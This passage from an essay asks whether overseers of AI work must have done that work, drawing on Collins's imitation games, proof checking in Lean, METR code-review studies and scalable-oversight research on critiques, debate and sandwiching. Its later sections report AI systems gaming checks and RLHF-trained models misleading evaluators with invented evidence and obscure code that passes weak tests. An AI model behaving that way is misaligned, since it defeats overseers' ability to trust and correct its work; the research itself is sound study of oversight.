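Collins scored the specialists 12 points higher than the social scientists, so he separated strong answers from weak ones at least as sharply as the specialists did. This is the best evidence in the experiments that someone who has never done the work can judge it. However, he gave the specialists only 23 points, 4 fewer than their peers had, and gave himself 28. He generally gives low marks, but when he checked, he found that he had marked one of the specialists' answers carelessly and misunderstood two others because his knowledge was out of date. An overseer who made the same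 mistakes with an AI system's work would raise false alarms.

All of this evidence comes from very few people. In gravitational-wave physics, it comes from one outsider who had an unusually long time to learn. The first game also excluded mathematics, which is a large part of what physicists do.

The more serious problem for oversight is that the games tested how people talked about a subject. Collins never had to find a mistake planted in a calculation or a detector design. The weak answers he marked down came from people who knew little about the subject and were doing their best, whereas an AI system's wrong answers can look like its right ones. In 2016, Collins described fluent speech by computers as "a distant dream". Language models now talk fluently about most technical subjects and still get things wrong, so fluent answers are weaker evidence of good judgement than they seemed then.

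### Whether an outsider needs to be near the work

Collins talked to physicists, visited their laboratories and saw their detectors. Rodrigo Ribeiro, who wrote his doctorate under Collins and Evans, thinks the visits matter. *Levels of immersion, tacit knowledge and expertise* (Ribeiro, 2013) links what people can learn to the kind of experience they have had. Ribeiro distinguishes talking with practitioners, being physically close enough to see them work, and doing the work. He compared this scheme with the accounts of trainees preparing to run a huge nickel plant in Brazil.

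Ribeiro and Lima (2016) argued that what a person can understand of a practice depends on the kind of exposure they have had to it. They wrote that there was "not a single example" of someone who had gained interactional expertise from talk alone. They also objected that an imitation game tests the judge as much as the pretender, since a judge who can't think of a revealing question will let almost anyone pass. Selinger and Mix had already argued in *On interactional expertise* (2004) that Collins misunderstood the body's role in understanding.

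Collins and Evans (2016) agree in their reply, *A thousand words is worth a picture*, that judges affect the result, but point out that the pretender still has to give plausible answers. They also say that Ribeiro and Lima confuse what is efficient with what is necessary when it comes to closeness to the work. Seeing the work helps people learn faster, and a researcher would be foolish to turn down the chance to join in, but this doesn't show that people can't learn without it.

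Collins and Evans's best evidence is the game with blind people, which they set up hoping to find where their own theory failed. A sighted judge asked how accurately a person can judge whether a tennis ball has landed on the line. A blind participant replied that players are usually badly placed to judge, because they aren't level with the line, and that not even a line judge could tell if a ball was one millimetre out. Collins and Evans admit that the experiment may not be perfect, because the participants had lost their sight early in life and were not blind from birth. It also concerned everyday matters that the participants had heard people discuss all their lives, and a hospital can't give a safety officer that much exposure to conversation about scans.

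Francis Halzen, the director of IceCube, a detector made from a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole, had never been to the Pole. He was a theoretical physicist with no special skill in building the equipment, but he often visited the laboratory near his university where much of it was built. He said that he went to talk to the engineers and didn't need to be near the apparatus. Collins similarly says that his own visits to LIGO mainly helped him get to know the physicists. A visitor there sees concrete covers, steel tubes and screens, and Collins couldn't interpret most of the displays.

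In the case most useful for oversight, Collins corrected a practitioner. On a visit to TAMA, a detector in Tokyo with unexplained noise, he learned that many people blamed light scattering off the inside of the beam tube. His host disagreed, because people could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. Later, at a conference in Kyoto, Sanders told Collins that scattered light was TAMA's problem. Collins described the shaking test, and Sanders changed his mind.

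Collins can't remember whether he shook the tube himself, and he and Evans argue that it doesn't matter, since Sanders was convinced by hearing about it. But Sanders managed a project that was building much larger detectors of the same kind, so he could see at once what the test implied. Someone who knew nothing about detectors could have learned very little from the same story. Collins was also passing on what a practitioner had told him. An outsider who does that can still be valuable, because errors often survive when the people who know better work elsewhere.

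The dispute makes little difference to most employers, because both sides agree that people learn faster near the work. A hospital, for example, should give its safety officer a seat in the room where radiologists read scans, whichever side is right. The dispute matters more for an overseer who works remotely and knows the practitioners only from calls.

### Keeping in touch with people who still do the work

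Collins accepts that an outsider's knowledge goes out of date without regular contact. One question in the 2015 test was which sources of noise physicists could reduce by building a detector underground. Part of the answer is gravity gradients, small changes in the gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors. Collins thought wind caused most of these by changing the density of the air, and that a shallow tunnel would be enough to deal with them. When the physicists' answers differed from his, he decided they were wrong.

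After many inquiries, he found that his answer had been right ten years earlier. Physicists had since learned that the air had little effect and that the serious problem was tiny ripples in the ground, which a detector could avoid only by being much deeper. Collins says he could have caught up on technical points like this in a short conversation, but he had no reason to start one because he didn't know he was out of date. He learned of the change only because he was investigating his own marking.

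Collins found it harder to recover his sense of whom to trust. Joseph Weber's claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost credibility by 1996, when he published a paper linking the waves to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked other physicists what they thought of the paper and found that he was the only one who had read it. To an outsider, the paper appears to report a major discovery, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of a website where physicists post their papers.

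Collins learned from the physicists themselves that they didn't take the paper seriously. But when LIGO made its first detection in September 2015, he knew only about 20 of the 45 people whose emails he kept from the first two days. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He often couldn't tell how seriously to take what the others wrote, and he says it takes years to learn how to judge this in a community.

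An outsider also needs a community that still does the work, which is why Collins and Evans call interactional expertise "parasitical". They expect that an individual's command of the practitioners' language would wither or become distorted without conversation with them to refresh it, though they say this still needs testing.

This condition could fail if AI systems take over most of the practice. Suppose the hospital's radiologists stop reading scans and only approve the system's reports. The safety officer could still sit with them every day, and for some years they would remember what they used to look for, but they would talk more and more about the software. He would be learning from people who, like Bainbridge's plant operators, relied on skills they had gained before the work was automated, and their successors might have no such skills to pass on.

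A fairly small group of practitioners might be enough to preserve the language that overseers need to learn. In gravitational-wave physics, each specialist does only one or two kinds of work and learns about the rest by talking to colleagues. Similarly, if a few radiologists in a hospital group kept reading scans without AI, they might preserve the language for many overseers, with much less effort than having every overseer practise. Nobody knows how many practitioners it would take. And if an AI system works in a way that no person ever has, there may be no practitioners for overseers to learn from.

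The officer could instead ask the AI system to teach him. Collins has long argued that computers cannot become members of a community as people do, which would make the system a poor substitute for radiologists. Even if he is wrong, an officer who learned from the system what a bleed looks like would probably learn its mistakes too, and would not notice when it repeated them.

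## The case that checking work is easier than doing it

People can judge some work without understanding it. Collins and his critics disagree about how an outsider comes to understand a field, but they agree that a good judge of the work has to understand it. But a customer who has no idea how a locksmith cuts a key can find out whether the copy is any good by trying it in the door.

The argument from such cases is that an overseer needs a reliable test of the result, not experience of producing it. With a perfect test, an overseer flags every wrong output and no right ones. Adding this check improves any AI system that makes mistakes, however rare they are. But the test doesn't enable the overseer to take over the task when the system fails, just as a customer who finds that the key won't turn is still locked out.

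### Factoring RSA-896

RSA-896 is a 270-digit product of two prime numbers, and finding them is one of a set of public challenges. RSA encryption, which protects a great deal of internet traffic and stored data, would be useless if people could easily factor the numbers it uses. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two primes, which he had found with Claude on 19 September 2026.

Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously for ten days.

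Checking the answer takes one multiplication. Each prime has 135 digits, so a person with a pencil would need 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications and many additions. A computer needs a fraction of a second. Anyone can do a small part of the check by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A wrong pair could pass this partial check by luck, but not the full multiplication.

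The person who multiplies the factors doesn't need to know anything about factoring methods, GPUs or Claude. It doesn't matter how well anyone supervised Claude while it worked on the software, because if Claude had introduced a bug that spoiled the answer, the product would have come out wrong.

But multiplying the numbers only shows whether they are the factors. A bank that wants to know when to replace its encryption keys has to estimate how quickly the work of factoring grows as the numbers get longer. RSA-896 is 896 bits long, and RSA keys are commonly 2,048 bits. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers keys of that length still too hard for non-quantum computers to break. The bank can't check this claim by multiplying, so it has to rely on somebody who knows about factoring.

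### Whether finding is always harder than checking

Computer scientists have a precise version of this question, called P versus NP. They count a method as quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. The class NP contains those where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". The question is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that anything quick to check is also quick to solve.

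Whether P equals NP is still an open question. Most researchers believe that they differ, but *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, acknowledges how little supports this belief. It gives two reasons, neither of which is a proof. Many people have looked for quick methods for the hardest problems in NP and failed, and a quick method for any one of them would also give quick methods for everything else in NP, which seems too good to be true.

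If P and NP were the same, people could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof wasn't too long. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, including whether P = NP. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) recalls a joke from that time that anyone who proved P = NP could use the result to solve the other six and collect all $7 million.

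In October 2026 researchers had to give up the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related assumption about how hard it is to find a solution. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition gives values for three variables, and at least one of the three has to match. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list. The hypothesis held that finding a solution takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero, so that each added variable multiplies the work by a constant factor.

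OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new method's running time is roughly 2 to the power of n × (log log n / √log n), up to a constant in the exponent. The part in brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks so slowly that it is still about 0.97 for a puzzle with a million variables, using logarithms to base 2. Fortnow expects the new method will never beat the one people already use in practice. It also gives nothing new for some other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

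An overseer can mostly ignore all this, because they need checking to be easy, not necessarily easier than finding the answer. Even if someone discovered how to factor huge numbers on a phone, multiplying the factors would still be a perfect check.

A more important limit is that the definition of NP guarantees quickly checkable evidence only for a "yes" answer. Someone who claims that a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution can prove it by showing the solution, but most researchers think that in general there is no short proof that a puzzle has none. Many of the outputs that overseers worry about are claims that something is absent. A report that the code has no security holes, or that the scan shows no bleed, doesn't give the overseer any evidence that can be checked quickly.

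### Accepting a proof without being able to find it

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which is slow and sometimes fails. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article that claimed to prove P ≠ NP. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article fell far short of a proof because it made an unwarranted assumption about every possible method for solving the problem. Computational Complexity (2025) printed a paragraph that called the publication "a complete embarrassment" and asked the publisher to find out how the article had passed peer review.

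Experienced researchers also accept many proofs they haven't checked. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous results in his own field, even after seeing the authors give talks on them. He trusted the authors and hoped others had read the papers.

A proof checker such as Lean replaces much of that trust. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a program rejects the proof unless every step follows from the ones before it by fixed rules.

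Checking a proof in Lean is much stricter than reading it. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a well-known argument that needs n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1. On paper nobody worries about this, because it holds once n is large enough. But with k = 2 and n = 3 it comes to 9/8, so the Lean proof has to handle short inputs separately. This strictness also means that checking takes more work. Another step in the argument was so obvious that Fortnow left it out of his 2025 write-up, but it turned out to be very complicated to put into Lean.

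OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker version. Two days after its release, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was dead. His reasons also included Anthropic's own proof and simpler ones that two researchers had already posted. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another simpler proof a month later. People had accepted the result even though the website that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the paper as mainly AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts".

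"Checked in Lean" guarantees less than it seems to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45 percent came with Lean code. OpenAI has since had to retract three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean is designed to catch. However, Lean itself had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, and AI systems sometimes look for ways to pass a check without doing what it was meant to test. Xena therefore recommends extra tests for AI-written Lean code, but as of November nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

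### Whether the theorem says what people meant

Even a flawless checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to judge whether that statement matches what people meant.

Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and the formal statement is "the output is always in ascending order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, so the proof would be valid even though the program is useless. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Most people can spot that omission once they look for it, but few could spot a similar one in a theorem in quantum physics.

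Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. It warns readers that, although Lean has checked the proofs, people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original ones.

The best example is OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI took the proof to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. In early November the committee was checking that the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and it finished by the end of the month. The members wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether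 the theorem proved is the one announced."

The formal theorem OpenAI offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

No proof checker could have found either problem. To notice that the theorem was too weak, the members had to know what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, and to notice the missing credit, they had to know who had done what. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the Clay Institute's official description of the problem. Expertise was still necessary, but the proof checker greatly reduced the experts' work by letting them concentrate on the statement and its definitions instead of following every step of a long argument.

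This doesn't settle whether the judges must be practitioners. Someone with Collins's kind of fluency might know what physicists mean by a term without being able to construct the theory. But writing a stronger formal test takes mathematics, and Collins's first imitation game left mathematics out.

### Being right and being understood

One of OpenAI's proofs extends Henry Yuen's research on quantum information. Yuen thought he might need an afternoon to check all the proof's calculations, but he added in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he still wouldn't know why anybody would have tried that approach, or what else it could prove. Fortnow had a similar experience as a student in 1985. He spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof, but had nothing to say when his adviser asked him for the intuition behind it.

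This has become a practical problem for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the field. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years.

The organisers now limit each author to five papers, publish all submissions with the authors' names, and require a video with each. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* specify a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a listed author, visible on screen, explains the main ideas and difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without assessing its mathematics.

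So the organisers now ask for more than correctness, in a field with about the best tests of correctness anywhere. They did this because they were running out of reviewing time, and because a conference is no use if speakers can't answer basic questions about their papers. Neither reason implies that people must understand a proof to know that it is right. The rule also doesn't require authors to have found the proof themselves, and an author who spent three months studying an AI's proof could make an excellent video. Hiring may change in a similar way. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, reports that a group of theory faculty wants departments to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand their own papers, for instance by having them explain the work at a blackboard.

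### Code that passes its tests

Programmers also test results, but their tests are rarely complete. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years, so programmers try a few dozen and hope the function works on the rest.

Tests also miss things that matter to the people who maintain the code. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 real tasks from open-source software projects to an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' own developers 38 percent of the time, but none of it was good enough to merge (add to the project) without changes. The code that worked still had problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and untidy structure, which METR estimated would take a developer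 another 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI systems from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests and that an overseer relying on those tests would therefore have accepted.

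The maintainers' reviews weren't a perfect test either. METR also showed them changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 percent of these. METR's estimate allows for this. The AI systems also couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments and try again, as human contributors normally can.

Both studies used models that are now old, but the standard remains hard to meet. In October 2026 Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, released *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades AI-written code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the company's comparison the following month, at 49.1 percent.

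Better tests can cover some of what maintainers look for, such as formatting or whether new code comes with its own tests. It is harder to write a test for whether a change fits the way the project is built or will cause problems in two years. Maintainers judge this much as the master baker judges whether a loaf is acceptable. The METR results show that the tests miss things practitioners care about, but neither study asked people who don't program to review the same changes, so we don't know whether only practitioners could have noticed what the tests missed.

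### The objection that checking is often as hard as doing

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people draw the wrong lesson from P and NP. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even if checking is easier than finding for those problems, that is very little evidence about problems in general.

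He gives an example in which checking is harder than doing. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since it can just print one word and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. An overseer who had to approve whatever programs an AI system produced could therefore face a harder task than the system did.

An overseer can require a proof that each program stops, and reject any program that comes without one. This will reject some good programs, but it will never approve one that runs forever. Lean works the same way. It can't determine whether an arbitrary mathematical claim is true, but it can check a proof that the author supplies in the right form. This approach works well wherever people know how to write down what they want, but for most jobs they don't.

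Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of ordinary life, though not all. Shoppers can tell a good phone from a bad one without being able to build either, and academics can review a paper in far less time than it took to write. He hoped that AI assistants would help people evaluate what they couldn't judge alone.

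Wentworth reads the evidence from shopping differently. In another essay from 2022, he discussed single-hose portable air conditioners. They blow air out of the room, which draws warm air in from outside through gaps, so they cool less well than models with two hoses. Buyers still gave them excellent ratings, because they could feel cold air coming out of the machine and had nothing to compare it with.

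Both of them are right about some flaws. A buyer soon notices that a phone's battery is dead by lunchtime, but not that its encryption is weak. Like Aristotle's householder, the buyer can judge by use only those flaws that show up before they do serious harm. Leike's example of academic reviewers is also weak evidence that outsiders can check work, since most reviewers do research themselves, and they missed the flaw in the claimed proof of P ≠ NP.

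The hospital could therefore ask which of the AI system's outputs could come with evidence that the safety officer can check. Calcium usually shows up as denser than fresh blood on a head scan, so the system could report the density of each bright patch it flags. The officer could compare that figure with a limit set by the radiologists and send back the doubtful ones, without learning to read a scan. This would deal with some of the false alarms, but it would not help with the scans on which the system flagged nothing, which include every bleed it missed.

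## The case for overseers who rely on other AI systems

The hospital's safety officer can't check the scans that the AI system didn't flag. But a second AI system could read those scans and list the places where the first may have missed a bleed. The officer could act on the list without being able to read a scan himself.

AI safety researchers study a harder version of this problem, which they call scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. These researchers are mainly concerned with work that nobody is good enough to check, unlike medical scans, which a hospital's radiologists can check. If an AI system does a task better than every practitioner, a rule that overseers must have done the task at its level would leave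 the system with no overseer.

The best practitioner would presumably still judge the work better than a novice. How much that helps depends on how far the system surpasses the practitioner.

### Questions that a web search can't answer

GPQA, the set of science questions on which the leading models beat human experts, gives a measure of the gap. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25 percent right. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field got only 34 percent, although they could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on average. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding mistakes they later acknowledged.

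Most model scores come from GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39 percent when GPQA came out in November 2023, and OpenAI puts the expert score at 70 percent. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 was the first model to beat PhD-level experts on these questions. GPT-6 Astra now has the top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3 percent.

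An expert who overruled GPT-6 Astra whenever she disagreed with it would therefore make its results worse, and a non-expert who did the same would make them even worse. Anyone can grade GPQA with the answer key, but overseers need a method for questions that have no key.

### Practising on problems that experts can still grade

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test such methods. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result.

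In an example from Bowman and colleagues, people with no clinical training would try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical textbook. If non-experts kept succeeding at tasks like this, and could tell when they had succeeded, their method might also work where no expert exists.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment. Participants could only chat with the model, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too little time to read it.

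| Percent correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, best method | 66 | 67 |
| People with the model | 75 | 77 |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78 | 86 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. They learned to ask the model for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the conversation and ask separately whether each option was true or false.

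These scores come from four people per task. Each group originally had five, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because those two scored 84 and 89 percent alone, better than the model. This was reasonable because sandwiching requires people who lack the skill, but it reduced an already small sample. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't.

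The combined vote was still wrong on 19 percent of the exam questions where its confidence was highest. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because the participants knew little about the subject and had few ways to check. Practitioners object that outside supervisors can be misled in this way, and the experiment didn't resolve that objection.

### Written critiques

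In plain conversation with a model, the overseer has to think of the right questions. A model can instead write a critique that lists what is wrong with a piece of work, ideally quoting the faulty parts. The overseer then only has to decide whether each criticism is correct, which is usually easier than finding the mistakes.

Jan Leike, who argued that evaluation is often easier than generation, worked on two studies at OpenAI of AI help for human evaluators. In the first, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for flaws in short summaries. The writers of some summaries had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found the planted flaws 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent of the time when they could see eight critiques from a model. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed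 (73 percent without help, 71 percent with it), so the readers weren't just accepting whatever the model wrote.

They still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model could detect that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw in a critique. An overseer who reads a short list of criticisms therefore can't assume that the model detected no other flaws.

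In the second study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and trained a critic, CriticGPT, to find such bugs. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "safedir", and it checked whether the file's address began with that folder's name. CriticGPT's critique was that an attacker could get round this check by giving another folder a name that starts the same way, such as "safedir2".

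CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because, despite their general programming experience, they sometimes lacked the necessary domain knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library.

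CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, much more often than the reviewers did. When reviewers worked with its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. Their main contribution was to reject false criticisms.

The reviewers were programmers, so this doesn't show that an outside supervisor could do the same. If a second system flags a possible bleed behind the left temple, the safety officer can look there and still not know whether it is one. But he can send the scan to the radiologist, who might not otherwise have looked at it again.

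### Debate between two models

A critique can be wrong, and a critique of the critique might expose the mistake. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues extended this idea in 2018 by proposing debate. Two copies of a model are assigned opposite answers to a question and argue for them. After every round, each can read and attack what the other wrote. After a fixed number of rounds, a judge who knows less than the debaters chooses an answer. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

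*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. Each question had two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text.

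Human judges chose the correct answer 60 percent of the time with no help, 78 percent when they could question a single AI adviser, and 88 percent after a three-round debate. The adviser argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. An overseer who asks one chatbot for its opinion is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

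But Khan's judges lacked only the story, and they could interpret verified quotations from it for themselves. In a debate about a head scan, both debaters could point to the same pale patch, one calling it blood and the other calcium. The officer would have the same evidence as the radiologist and still not know which debater was right.

### Splitting the task into parts

Decomposition is meant to close that gap by breaking one question that the overseer can't answer into many that they can. These might be whether the scan covers the whole head, how dense each bright patch is and whether the report mentions every patch. People or simpler AI systems check the parts, and their answers together give a verdict on the whole. In one version, people first train a model on a checking task that they can judge, then use it to help them judge a harder task, and so on. Bowman's participants improvised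 a simple form of decomposition by testing each exam answer separately.

Small errors accumulate when a verdict depends on judging every part correctly. If an overseer judges each of 20 parts correctly 98 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the overseer will judge all 20 correctly only about 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰).

Somebody also has to choose the questions. Bleeding can push the brain to one side, and if the list has no question about this, the officer could get 20 correct answers and still miss it. A radiologist would know to include that question. An AI system might too, but then the officer has to trust its list, which he can judge no better than the original report.

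### What people add to today's models

The models in these experiments were much weaker than current ones, so the people had more to contribute. Newer studies are less encouraging about what people add.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people doing Google DeepMind's task of checking whether AI outputs were factually correct. An AI assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much, a form of automation bias, when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it displayed only search results and evidence. Khan's verified quotations may have helped for the same reason, since they gave judges something to assess for themselves.

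Jain and colleagues also combined human and AI ratings based on the AI rater's confidence, and the combination did better than either alone. That advantage nearly disappeared on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which collected judgements from over 420 people, found that combining them with AI judgements raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Choosing perfectly between the two would have raised it by 8.9 points, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the items, but most of the time nobody could tell which items those were.

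The largest recent test of debate with human judges had more encouraging results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

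Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. In a separate group advised by a single AI, accuracy changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. But the debate group started 10 points lower and finished only about 9 points higher, so the difference between the two methods is smaller than the changes suggest. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

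These results are all far below the 88 percent in Khan's experiment. Khan's judges had verified quotations from a text that settled the question, whereas Carro's had only two rival accounts. Khan and colleagues also trained their judges and kept the best 21 of 30, while each participant in Carro's debate experiment judged one short debate. Much of the gap could be due to the quotations, which would mean that debate works best when judges have reliable evidence to check, or to the training and selection, which would mean that judging debates takes practice.

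Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI model doesn't look safe. When not told to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that could have been chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent.

Stronger systems are also harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and a contest over hidden security holes in code. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability between the system and its overseer, but success rates fell in all four games as the system grew stronger.

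### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

The models discussed so far had no particular incentive to mislead the overseer, except where researchers told them to argue for a wrong answer, but ordinary training can create one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then steers the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, training rewards those answers too.

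Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They had models answer questions about long passages and write programs, both before and after such training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know which outputs came from the trained model.

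Training hardly improved the models' work, but the share of it that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The share of wrong answers they caught fell from 59 to 35 percent in one version of the question-answering experiment and from 53 to 30 percent in another. The share of faulty programs they caught fell from 70 to 52 percent.

When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full official set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests but failed evaluators' tests at the first attempt.

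The ten students who evaluated the programs had experience with Python, so having done the task didn't protect them from being misled. A professional might have been harder to mislead, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators with different levels of skill. They also had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they imitated how their evaluators judged by rewarding programs for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to satisfy this stand-in for human approval, and what it learned also worked on the human evaluators.

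One reply is that the evaluators were rushed, and a hospital or a software company could allow much more than ten minutes. However, Wen and colleagues point out that the ratings companies use to train and advertise models often come from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each. Another reply is that the models were small and are now old, though a more capable model is better able both to be right and to persuade people.

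Another reply is that when Wen and colleagues, in the same study, rewarded a model for being correct instead of for seeming correct, its work improved and its mistakes misled people far less. Developers can do this where they have complete tests or a proof checker, but not for the tasks that motivate scalable oversight, because nobody has the right answers to them.

Supporters of AI assistance can also object that Wen's evaluators worked without it. Critiques helped Saunders's readers find flaws that people had planted to mislead them. But a critic that learns from human approval might learn to write convincing criticisms instead of true ones. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the people who rated CriticGPT's critiques a description of the planted bug, so the raters knew what a good critique should contain. In the researchers' automated tests, critics trained without planted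 bugs did much worse.

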